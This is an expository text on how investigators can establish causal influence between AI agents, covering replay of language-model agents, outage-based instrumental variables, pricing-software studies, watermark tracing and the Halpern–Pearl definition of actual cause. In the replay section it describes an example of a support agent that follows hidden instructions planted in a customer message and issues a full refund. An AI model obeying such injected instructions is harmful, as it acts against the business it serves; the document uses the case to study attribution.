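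*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, demonstrated the difference between observing and intervening with small simulated agents. One agent had learned to find a reward at either end of a T-shaped corridor. During its training, the floor was always sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. In these corridors, the agent went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left. When the researchers placed the reward without regard to the floor, the figure fell to 53.6%, because the agent had been following the floor. Another agent, trained on every combination of floor and reward, went left 99.6% of the time in both tests when the reward was on the left.

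Observation may not show who is following whom either. In another of their experiments, a red agent and a blue agent stepped left or right at the same moment. One chose at random and the other usually copied it, so the record looked the same whichever agent led. The researchers then forced the red agent to go left. If blue went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 50% to 82%. If blue also went left, it fell to 36%. A single forced move is weak evidence, because a blue leader would match it half the time by chance. These figures imply that the imitator copies about 89% of moves. If blue matched nine out of ten forced moves, the odds that red was leading would be about 40 to 1.

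An investigator's options depend on what the investigator controls. The operator of a shared environment can change what agents see, an agent's owner can rerun the agent, and an outsider usually has to wait for an unplanned event.

### What the environment's operator can randomise

The operator controls the channel through which A's acts reach B. In the experiment described earlier, Facebook used this control to hide friends' links from a small random share of users. A marketplace could do the same with kettle prices. Each time A cut its price, a coin toss would decide whether B saw the new price at once or kept seeing the old one for an hour.

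Suppose A makes 200 price cuts and B sees 100 of them immediately. B cuts its own price within the hour after 60 of the visible cuts and 25 of the hidden ones. The difference of 35 percentage points has a standard error of about 6.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. B's response to the hidden cuts also shows how often it would have cut its price anyway.

The experiment measures different effects depending on which sellers the marketplace hides A's price cut from. Suppose a third seller follows A, and B follows the third seller. If the marketplace hides the cut only from B, the experiment measures only B's direct response, because B may react through the third seller whether or not it sees the cut. Hiding the cut from every other seller measures the whole effect, including the part that passes through others.

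An operator that does not want to hide prices can delay showing them by a random time of up to an hour. If B is responding to A's price, B's price change should come later by the same amount on average. If both agents are responding to the same news, B will change its price when the news reaches it, however long A's price is delayed.

Hiding individual prices may not isolate B, because B can detect a rival's price cut from its own falling sales, as one agent in Bichler and colleagues' market did. The operator can instead switch the whole market between two states in random order, such as showing rivals' prices in some weeks but not others. Each period must outlast the agents' memory of the previous one. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment read the previous 100 rounds of prices. If their market had alternated every 50 rounds, every later prompt would have contained prices from both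 states. With periods of 300 rounds, the analyst could discard the first 100 of each.

In a simulation, the operator can also stop an agent completely. In *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer trained a drone to guide a rover to a target that only the drone could detect. They ran 50 trials with the drone free to move and 50 with it frozen, using the same target positions. The free drone led the rover to the target every time, but when the drone was frozen, the rover stayed near the start and visited only four positions. The researchers had trained the pair to work this way, so the result mainly confirms that the test detects influence they already knew existed. Freezing the drone is also only one possible change. A drone that flew in the wrong direction would probably have misled the rover rather than stopped it, so a claim of influence should state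 what agent A does in the comparison.

### Replaying an agent with one thing changed

An owner can control their agent, though not what a marketplace shows. A's owner can randomise A's prices, as above. B's owner can replay B's decision by taking the log of what B had read by 10:05, changing A's price in the log from €36 back to €40, and running B again from that point.

Déletang and colleagues describe the cleanest version of the method. Their simulator treats the agent and its environment as one program and draws every random choice from a recorded seed. An analyst can rewind a run to any step, change something there and run a new branch forward. Because the seed is the same, any difference between the branches comes from the change.

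Two recent methods apply replay to language-model agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents a run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's state consists of its instructions, its tool descriptions and all messages so far. The language model samples an action given this state, and a tool returns a result. An analyst can resample the action, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another language model.

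B read A's price with a tool, so to test whether A influenced B, the owner needs to replace that tool's result. Suppose the owner runs B 50 times with A's price at €36 and 50 times with it at €40, and B cuts its price in 41 of the first set and 6 of the second. A's cut then raised the probability of B cutting its price from 12% to 82%. The owner needs the runs at €36, even though they already know how B responded to that price, because B might respond differently the next time.

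Resampling an action is instead a way to find which of an agent's own steps mattered. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. If the analyst resamples the lookup, everything after it also runs again, including the decision. Some of the new runs end without a refund, so the harmless lookup seems to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would, which in this case is the decision to refund.

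This rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, but not who influenced the agent. The hidden instructions came from outside, and testing their effect requires replacing the message. The answer can also depend on the number of replays. If the last important step has only a small effect, a test with too few replays will miss it and select an earlier one.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to repair failed runs. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the method substitutes each one and recomputes the later steps. It identifies a step as responsible for the failure if any of its corrections makes the run succeed. The method repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs on tests of arithmetic, programming and web research.

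A successful correction is weaker evidence of influence than a replay with A's price changed. Suppose A writes a false figure into a shared file and B copies it. Correcting either agent's step would rescue the task. If only B's step is tested, we learn that B could have prevented the failure, but we learn nothing about A. Some of the corrections also relied on information the agent never had, because the prompts that asked for them included the right answer for reference. Leaving it out lowered the results by 21 percentage points on one web-research test and 6 on the other. Where no program could rerun the later steps, a language model predicted whether the altered run would have succeeded.

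For cooperating agents, the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a closer match, a method called C3. It fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions, and measures how the rest of the task goes after each one.

### What replay needs, and where randomness limits it

Replay needs several things that an outsider seldom has:

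- The exact state. This includes the agent's hidden instructions and everything it had read, and a public price history contains neither.
- The same model. A provider may have updated or withdrawn it since.
- Tools that are safe to run again. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, because a real one might issue a second refund.
- The other agents, if the question goes beyond B's next move. Fish and colleagues could replay many rounds of their market because they ran both sellers. B's owner does not have A's agent, so can find out how B would have answered €40 but not what A would have done next.

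Detailed logging can also change how an agent behaves. CausalFlow requires the agent to label each step with a type and list the earlier steps it used. In this format, the agent solved 75.0% of the arithmetic problems before any repair, while the same model solved 88.1% when answering freely. An owner who adds such logging only for an investigation is therefore studying an agent that behaves slightly differently from the original.

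Replaying a language model from complete logs may not reproduce its original action. Shah explains that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. Some recent models do not offer the setting. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A model running alone on the owner's machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

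Because the agents' outputs are random, small effects take many replays to detect. To distinguish a 60% chance of a price cut from a 50% chance, the owner would need almost 400 replays of each version. Fifty replays give an estimate of how likely B would have been to cut its price if A had stayed at €40. They cannot show what B would have done at 10:05 that day, because nobody can restore the random draws behind its original answer.

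Déletang and colleagues also consider what an analyst can do without access to the agent. In their example, the analyst has seen an unknown agent pick up a red reward in one room and wants to know what it would have done in the other. They trained one agent to prefer red rewards and another to prefer green, and used the pair as a reference population. From the single observation, they calculated a 99.2% probability that the unknown agent would also have picked red in the other room. This figure depends on the assumption that every agent is one of those two kinds. An outsider who runs a public model with guessed instructions to see how a competitor's agent might react makes a similar assumption. If the guessed agent undercuts A, this shows only that such an agent could have done so, not that B did.

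### The instrumental-variable ratio

An outsider can sometimes intervene by opening a seller account, listing the kettle at €34 on random days, and checking whether B responds by listing it at €33.90. If so, this would show that B follows the cheapest rival, although B might not react to A in particular.

Otherwise, the outsider has to look for an event that changes A's behaviour as an experimenter would have. Outages are good candidates. Suppose A's agent runs on a provider that sometimes goes down. On normal days, A cuts its price by an average of €2.00 and B by €1.20. During outages, A's average cut falls to €0.50 and B's to €0.60. The instrumental-variable estimate divides one change by the other:

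```
B's response to A = change in B's average cut / change in A's average cut
                  = (1.20 − 0.60) / (2.00 − 0.50)
                  = 0.60 / 1.50
                  = 0.4
```

B cuts 40 cents for each euro that A cuts. On normal days B's cuts are 60% as large as A's, but that comparison includes cuts that B makes for its own reasons. If B's response is linear, B would still cut by €0.40 on average without any cuts from A.

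The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- The outage changes A's behaviour substantially. If A's average cut fell only from €2.00 to €1.90, the investigator would be dividing by 0.10, and a chance difference of five cents in B's average would change the answer by 0.5.
- The outage does not coincide with anything else that affects B's prices. This can fail if the provider goes down because many people are using it, since the same hours may also be busy for shops. Comparing each outage with the same hours on nearby days helps.
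- The outage affects B only through A. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and the price history cannot prove it.

The exclusion restriction fails if both agents run on the provider that went down. Suppose B ignores A, but its agent misses half of its price updates during an outage. B's average cut falls from €1.20 to €0.60, and the formula gives 0.4, although the true response is zero. In general, the estimate equals the true response plus the ratio of the outage's direct effect on B to A's change of €1.50. The estimate can also be too low. If B does pass on 40% but its owner takes over during outages and cuts €0.30 more than the agent would have, B's average falls by only €0.30, and the estimate is 0.2.

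As in the toaster test from the discussion of hidden common causes, if B's toaster prices also stop changing during the outage, B probably uses the same provider as A. The best outages to use are those at a provider that only A uses, but two providers can fail together. In *AIDA*, a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers, Wu (2026) found that among disruptions at model developers with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service the developer depended on and 19% came from overload, the busy-hour problem above. But 95% of the developers' status reports gave no cause.

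The ratio also describes only B's response to the cuts that the outage prevented. If A keeps matching the lowest price by a fixed rule while its model is unavailable, the outage gives no information about how B responds to cuts made by that rule.

Model updates can serve the same purpose but are usually harder to use. An outage ends, so A's and B's behaviour should return to normal, and an investigator can check whether it does. An update is usually permanent, so anything else that changes in the following weeks may distort the comparison. Every agent on the updated model may also change at once. The Moltbook shutdown had this problem in an extreme form. It interrupted every account, so investigators could not use it to separate one agent's influence from another's.

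### What outages have shown about trading

Several studies have used outages to measure how much traders depend on AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) compares US stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that they found eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. They also searched the news to check that no other services had failed at the same time. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) measures how individual investors' trading changed during ChatGPT outages. Wu studied trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which publicly records each new program's release and every trade it makes.

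| Study | Outages | Behaviour | Change during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Volume of US stock trading | About −10% |
| He | ChatGPT outages | Individual investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Wu | Anthropic and OpenAI outages, 2025–2026 | Addresses releasing a new trading program | −33% on the day of an eight-hour outage |
| Wu | Outages at 17 model developers, 2025–2026 | Trades by existing arbitrage programs | −1%, indistinguishable from zero |

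The details support a causal effect of the outages. In the first study, trading volume fell only about 30 minutes after an outage began, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. This suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. In Wu's data, the same operators did not release significantly fewer programs of other kinds. Releases of trading programs were still a third below normal two days after the outage and appeared to rebound on the third day, but the rebound was not statistically significant.

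Other researchers have used outages to test suspected effects of AI. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that individual investors' trades began to follow AI-generated judgements of company news soon after ChatGPT's release and stopped doing so during outages. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) finds that hedge funds that adopted AI earned 3–5% a year more than others, after adjusting for risk, and uses outages to test whether AI explains the difference. A gradual trend is a less plausible explanation for a pattern that disappears during outages.

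These studies estimate the influence of an AI service on the people and programs that use it, not the influence of one trader on another. They are closer to the denominator of the ratio, since they show how much an outage changes users' behaviour. To use an outage to study influence between traders, an investigator would also need to know which traders use the service, and Wu notes that the blockchain does not record this. If nobody else changed their behaviour, a 33% fall in releases means that at least a third of them normally depended on the services that failed. The uncertainty in Wu's estimate puts this rough lower limit anywhere from 8% to 51%.

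Wu's last result is a warning about using outages as an instrument. Once released, an arbitrage program runs by itself and decides in milliseconds, whereas a call to a hosted language model takes seconds. An outage therefore does not change what the program does, so the denominator of the ratio is close to zero. Steady behaviour by other traders during the outage is not evidence that the program has no influence on them.

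Rare events can also produce misleading results. Some Ethereum programs make money by liquidating loans whose collateral has lost value. In Wu's main sample, liquidations during outages were about a quarter as frequent as at the same hours on nearby days, which could suggest that the programs depend on AI. But liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, so a few busy comparison days can make the number during an ordinary outage look unusually low. In one comparison, liquidations were already low before the outages started. Wu's additional tests did not settle what caused the shortfall.

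### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Companies rarely announce when they start using a pricing agent, so Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred the dates from prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017.

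Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarise its final method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four markers at each station: how often it changed prices in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week that best divided the station's history into two different periods. They classified a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them with changes in the summer of 2017.

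A station with a better manager might both adopt software and earn more, so comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough to show the software's effect. The researchers therefore used an instrument, the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted. Head offices often subsidise new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt if its brand supports the software, whoever manages it. As in the outage example, the estimate is a ratio, here the difference in margins associated with the brand's share divided by the difference in adoption.

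Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. The researchers released their first figures in a draft with the same title (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). That draft used a different set of markers, three in all, including the average size of price changes.

| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
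|---|---|---|
| Markers of adoption | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Stations classified as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where every station adopted | About 38% | Almost 40% |

The share of adopters and the average effect both depend heavily on the choice of markers, but the result for markets where every station adopted hardly changed. That result is therefore more dependable, and it is also the most relevant to influence. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The gains required every station to adopt, which suggests that the programs were responding to one another's posted prices. The researchers also found that, where all stations had adopted, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

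The weakest part of the design is the exclusion restriction. The researchers argue that a head office's decision is unrelated to conditions at a single station, which is reasonable. But a head office that introduces software may change its pricing policy or supply terms at the same time, which would affect margins at all its stations. A new brand-wide pricing policy without any software could even cause sudden changes in two markers and be counted as adoption. The draft helps to answer this objection with another instrument, local broadband quality, which varies by place rather than by brand and gave similar but somewhat larger effects.

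The study also cannot show whether competing stations bought their software from the same company. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census to find out. If one vendor set prices for a whole town, it would be a common cause of the stations' prices, and their programs might not be reading one another's prices.

### Marking content and following the mark

An investigator who can post in a shared environment can also mark its contents, most simply with an invented word or product code. If the investigator puts one harmless code in a forum and a different one on a product page, and agent B later repeats the first, the text reached B from the forum. Choosing the codes at random rules out a common cause, because no shared model or news feed would lead B to produce the same string. The investigator still cannot tell from the repeated code whether B read the forum itself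 or copied another agent that did, or whether the post affected B's prices.

Agents can also influence one another through training, when a developer trains a new model on another model's text. A statistical watermark can trace this influence even if the new model repeats none of the original phrases. As the first model writes, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about half the time, and watermarked text uses them more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words.

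A model trained on such text picks up part of the preference. Suppose 52% of the words in its output are favoured ones. In 10,000 words, this is 200 more than expected, or four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. In 1,000 words, the excess is only 20, which chance could easily produce. This test therefore needs a lot of output from the suspected model.

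In 2024, Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues trained models on instructions and answers, some written by a watermarked model. They could detect the watermark in the trained models with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text carried it. In 2025, Sander, Fernandez and others applied the idea to test questions. They reworded the questions with a watermarked model, trained small models on known amounts of the reworded text, and detected the training when there was enough of it to raise the models' scores.

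The random key serves the same purpose as random assignment in an experiment. Two models that share an architecture and most of their training data may make the same mistakes, but those similarities would not lead both to favour words that a secret key picked out. A mark in the second model is therefore good evidence that watermarked text reached it, though possibly through a third party that republished the text. Watermarks are much less useful for tracing a single exchange, such as B's reply to one of A's posts, because the reply may be only 50 words long and B may have rephrased everything it read. An invented code would work better in that case.

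## Deciding whether one act caused one event

Experiments and outages can show that agent A tends to influence agent B, but not whether A caused a particular act by B. In the marketplace experiment, B cut its price after 60% of A's visible cuts and 25% of its hidden ones, but we can't tell from these rates which of B's cuts A caused. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. A court deciding who pays for a particular loss needs to know the actual cause.

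Under the traditional legal test, an act caused an event if the event would not have happened but for the act. This test fails when something else was about to produce the same event. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so by this test Suzy's throw didn't break the bottle, even though it did. Agents that react to the same prices or news often act within seconds of each other, so an investigator should expect such cases.

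### The Halpern–Pearl definition

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) defines actual causes in a way that handles the bottle example, and Halpern modified the definition in 2015. Both versions start from a structural causal model and a context, which gives the values of the background variables in the case being judged. The equations must have no loops, so that the context fixes every other variable. Modelling feedback therefore requires a separate variable for each moment, as in the kettle graph.

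Let X = x be the suspected act, or several acts together, and let E be the event. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

```
AC1  X = x and E both happened.
AC2  There is another value x′ of X, and a set W of other variables, such that
     E would not have happened if X had been x′ while W kept its actual values.
AC3  No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.
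```

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Otherwise, the investigator applies the but-for test while holding the variables in W at their actual values. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The 2005 version has the same AC1 and AC3, but its AC2 also lets the investigator give other variables values that they did not have:

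```
AC2  The variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there
     are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that
     (a) with X = x′ and W = w′, E does not happen;
     (b) with X = x, E still happens when any of the variables in W take their
         values from w′ and any of those in Z keep their actual values.
```

Part (b) limits this freedom. Without it, Billy would count as a cause, because whether the bottle broke would have depended on him if Suzy had not thrown. The 2005 version strengthened part (b). Under the 2001 version, a person who loaded a gun that nobody fired could be a cause of a death from someone else's shot.

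The choice between versions of the definition often makes no difference. Halpern proves that a single act that passes the but-for test is a cause under every version, so an investigator can try that test first and turn to the rest of the definition only if the act fails it. He also proves that any act that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause by itself in the earlier two.

### One market, three halts

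Suppose an exchange halts trading once sales reach 10 units, and agents A and B are the only sellers, with orders of a and b units. The simplest model has one equation, under which trading halts if a + b is at least 10.

When A and B each sell 6, sales without A's order would have been 6 and trading would have continued. The same is true of B's order, so each order is a but-for cause and every version gives the same answer.

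Suppose A and B each sell 10 units at the same instant. Neither order is a but-for cause of the halt, because the other would have triggered it alone. The 2005 version lets the investigator set b to 0, and the halt then depends on A. Part (b) also holds, because A's 10 units trigger a halt whether B sells 0 or 10. A's order is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. The 2015 version keeps b at 10 when the investigator tests A, so the halt happens even if A sells nothing. Only changing both orders prevents the halt, so the pair is the cause and each order is part of it.

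**A's 10 units trigger the halt, and the exchange then rejects B's order for 10.** A now seems to be the only cause, but the one-equation model cannot show this, because it treats the two orders exactly as before. The model needs variables for what the exchange filled:

```
filled_A = a
filled_B = b if filled_A is below 10, otherwise 0
halt if filled_A + filled_B is at least 10
```

To test A under the 2015 version, the investigator freezes filled_B at its actual value of 0 and sets a to 0. Nothing sells and trading continues, so A is a cause. To test B, the investigator sets b to 0, but A's 10 units still trigger the halt whatever else is frozen, so B is not a cause. The 2005 version gives the same result. The investigator would have to test B in a case where A sells nothing, and part (b) then requires the halt to occur even with filled_B held at 0. It does not occur, because nothing sells.

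Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility. This degree equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change to make the event depend on the act. It is 0 if the act is not a cause.

| Case | But-for cause | 2005 version | 2015 version | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | Each | Each | Each | 1 each |
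| 10 and 10 at once | Neither | Each | Only the pair | 1/2 each |
| A's 10, then B's 10 rejected | Neither | A | A | A: 1 or 1/2; B: 0 |

The last row gives two figures for A, depending on whether the investigator may consider a market that leaves B's order unfilled for no reason.

The degree of responsibility also quantifies diffuse causation. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter in an 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6 for the result, compared with 1 for each winning voter in a 6–5 election. If 20 agents each sold one unit at the same instant, ten others would have to drop out before any one order became decisive, so each agent's responsibility would be 1/11. Under the 2015 version, any 11 of the 20 orders together would be a cause of the halt.

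The two versions also differ when the orders are unequal. Suppose A sells 12 and B sells 6, and the exchange fills both. The 2015 version makes only A a cause, since A's order was enough on its own and B's was not. Under the 2005 version, B is also a cause if A could have sold between 4 and 9 units, because B's order would then have been decisive. If A could only have sold 12 or nothing, B is not a cause. Oddly, whether B is a cause under this version depends on an order size that A never chose.

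Halpern discusses the same problem with two companies that pollute a river and is unsure of the right answer. He notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause. He suggests using Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it considered possible before it acted. If B thought A equally likely to sell 0, 6 or 12, B's responsibility under the 2015 version would be 0, 1 or 0 respectively, so its degree of blame is 1/3. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may prefer to use what the agent should have known, and that neither degree of responsibility nor degree of blame settles moral responsibility.

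### What the trace must contain

The three halts show which facts an investigator needs:

- **Rejected orders.** Many public trade histories list only completed sales. In the third case, such a history would show 10 units from A and nothing from B. The investigator would correctly name A as the cause but would wrongly conclude that stopping A would have prevented the halt.
- **The sequence of processing.** If both orders have the timestamp 10:00:00, the second and third cases look alike unless the exchange also recorded the rejection or a sequence number.
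- **The exact rule.** If the exchange counts orders received rather than units sold, B's order can matter even though nobody filled it.
- **Every other seller.** Halpern and Pearl assume that all the relevant facts are available. If a third agent sold 4 units in the first case, neither A nor B is a but-for cause any longer.
- **What each agent had read.** Suppose A sells 4 and B sells 10. If B sold only because it saw A's sale, trading would have continued without A, so A's small order is a cause of the halt. If B would have sold anyway, A's order is not a cause.

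The last item is the question of influence that the earlier sections dealt with, now about a single order.

An investigator who lacks one of these facts can still average over the possibilities. Suppose two orders of 10 arrived in the same second, and similar records suggest a 70% chance that the exchange rejected B's order. B's responsibility is then 0 with probability 0.7 and 1/2 with probability 0.3, for an expected value of 0.15. The investigator needs separate evidence to support the 70% estimate.

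### Choosing the variables

Adding a variable for whether the exchange filled B's order changed the verdict from A and B jointly causing the halt to A alone causing it. Critics object that an investigator could get almost any verdict this way. Suppose that A and B each sell 10 at the same instant and that the only possible order sizes are 0 and 10. B's owner proposes an extra variable S, which is 1 if B reached the limit without A's help. Trading halts if A sells 10 or if S is 1, which happens in the same circumstances as in the original model. But S was actually 0, and if the investigator holds it at 0 and sets A's order to 0, trading continues. Under this model, A is a cause of the halt and B is not part of any cause.

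Halpern analyses the same construction with a forest fire that a match and a lightning strike would each have started. He thinks the verdict should change when the variable is added, because adding it means that the modeller cares whether the lightning in particular started the fire. Halpern and Pearl likewise call the dependence on the model "a feature of our model, not a bug". In their view, it focuses the argument on which model represents the situation better, which lawyers already argue about.

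This reply works when the disagreement is about facts. For example, an exchange either filled B's order or rejected it, and its records can show which. But S corresponds to no separate event, so A's owner could add a mirror-image variable that puts all the blame on B, and the trace would support both models equally well. An investigator can guard against this by accepting only variables that stand for something the environment recorded or could have recorded.

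### What counts as normal

Equations can also leave out what people expect to happen. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The 2005 version makes the antidote a cause of survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) calls such results a serious defect and repairs it by adding a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. In a later version that Halpern developed with Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined case counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The case with poisoned coffee is less normal, so it does not count.

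The 2015 version needs this repair less often. Under it, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. But it still gives a strange answer if an assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed, removing the antidote kills the drinker, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern again appeals to normality, because poison without the antidote contradicts the assassin's own behaviour.

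The same appeal causes trouble for the third halt. To show that A caused it, the 2015 version requires a case in which A sells nothing, B orders 10 units, and the exchange leaves B's order unfilled although trading is open. That breaks the exchange's rule, so a strict normality test would remove the only cause. The 2005 version also allows a case in which B never placed an order, which is quite normal. Chockler and Halpern noticed a related effect in the rock-throwing example, where Suzy's responsibility is 1 if they allow a case in which Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses, and 1/2 if they do not.

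An investigator who uses normality should therefore state what counts as normal before examining the suspects. If the exchange often rejects orders for other reasons, such as a failed credit check, an unfilled order on an open market is not especially abnormal, and A remains a cause.

### Where the equations come from

Halpern and Pearl argue that it isn't circular to find causes with a model that already contains causal relationships, because the model's equations hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and their definition applies this knowledge to one fire. When no log links two agents, the general knowledge has to come from another source.

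Some of the rules that agents follow are public, like an exchange's halt rule. A clean trace can reveal the others if the agent follows a fixed formula. Under the two sellers' rules in the fly book case, bordeebook would not have charged $134.97 if profnath had not reset its price. The reset was therefore a but-for cause of that price, and the two price histories are enough to establish this.

When an agent's formula isn't visible, the investigator has to estimate an equation for it, and errors in that equation can make the verdict wrong. For example, the equations for the matching market and the shared-cost market give opposite verdicts on the same pair of prices. Experiments on the agents help, but the equation they produce usually gives the probability that B acts rather than a definite prediction. In that case, the investigator can estimate only how likely it is that A's act was necessary.

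### The probability that the act was necessary

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that the event would not have occurred without the act, given that both did occur. Their lower and upper bounds on it need no knowledge of the equations. If there is no confounding, and the event happens at rate p₁ with the act and at a lower rate p₀ without it, then

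```
(p₁ − p₀) / p₁  ≤  PN  ≤  min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁
```

Suppose that, over a long period, trading halts on 30% of the days when A sells and on 12% of the days when A does not. Today A sold and trading halted. Out of 100 days on which A sells, 30 have a halt, and about 12 would have had one even if A had not sold. At least 18 of the 30 halts would therefore not have happened without A's sale, so the probability that A's sale was necessary for today's halt is at least 18/30, or 0.6.

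The upper bound is 1 because the 12 halts that would have happened without A's selling may all belong to the 70 days when trading continued. In that case, all 30 actual halts needed A's selling, and on those 12 days its selling prevented a halt, perhaps because B saw it and held back a larger order. If A's selling never prevents a halt, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the probability is exactly 0.6. Monotonicity is a natural assumption for a poison, but it is doubtful for agents that react to each other.

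Courts have often required an act to more than double the risk before treating it as the probable cause. Here the rate rises 2.5 times, so A's act meets that requirement. Tian and Pearl show that the requirement is conservative. Without confounding, the probability that the act caused the event must exceed one half whenever the risk more than doubles. A smaller increase does not rule out A's act as the probable cause, because with rates of 20% and 12%, for example, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

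Confounding can make the lower bound too high. Suppose A sells on half of all days and tends to choose turbulent ones. The exchange blocks A's orders on randomly chosen days and finds that trading halts on 18% of them, compared with 12% of the days when A chooses not to sell. Without A, trading would therefore halt on 24% of the days when A wants to sell, and the lower bound on the probability that A's selling caused a halt falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

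| What the investigator has | PN |
|---|---|
| Trace only, confounding possible | 0 to 1 |
| Trace, no confounding | 0.6 to 1 |
| Trace, no confounding, A never prevents a halt | 0.6 |
| Trace and experiment | 0.2 to 1 |
| Trace and experiment, A never prevents a halt | 0.2 |

The first row matters most to an investigator who has only the environment's history. Unless something excludes a common cause, the frequencies give no information about whether one act caused one event. An experiment can also test monotonicity, the assumption that A's selling never prevents a halt. In this example, trading halts on 21% of all days. If blocking A had raised that figure, A's selling would sometimes have been preventing halts.

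These limits also do not account for sampling error. If the rates of 30% and 12% came from only 100 days of each kind, the lower bound, estimated at 0.6, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.78.

Knowing what kind of day it was can help more than collecting data from more days. Suppose a quarter of days are turbulent, whether or not A sells. On turbulent days, trading halts 60% of the time when A sells and 42% when it doesn't. On calm days, the rates are 20% and 2%. The overall rates are still 30% and 12%, but the lower bound on the probability that A's selling caused the halt is 0.3 on a turbulent day and 0.9 on a calm one. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from such additional measurements. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds when the investigator knows only part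 of the causal graph. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for causes and effects with more than two values, such as order sizes.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's replayed decisions. With the earlier replay rates of 82% and 12%, the probability that A's cut was necessary for B's is at least 0.85.

An agent's act can have a low probability of necessity and still be the actual cause of an event. In the third halt, trading would have stopped without A, because the exchange would have filled B's order. The probability that A's order was necessary is therefore zero, although A's order is the actual cause. Halpern and Pearl also treat the two ideas as related but different. An investigator needs the probability of necessity to judge whether removing A would have prevented the loss, and the actual cause to judge whose act brought it about.

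### Long sequences of acts

A market or a shared folder usually involves many acts, and each changes what the other agents see next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) applies the definitions of actual cause to a standard model of this situation, in which several agents act step by step and each sees only part of the environment. The paper converts this model into a structural causal model, which makes it possible to ask what the other agents would have done if one agent had acted differently at, say, step 5. In the paper's simulations, different definitions led to qualitatively different shares of responsibility.

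Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent's share of responsibility should reflect how many actual causes it takes part in, and whether it can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. In the trading halt, one operator could lower its apparent responsibility by selling 10 units from each of three accounts at the same instant. Each account's responsibility for the halt would be 1/3, but if the investigator merged the accounts into one seller, that seller's responsibility would be 1. Investigators should therefore check for shared operators before calculating responsibility.

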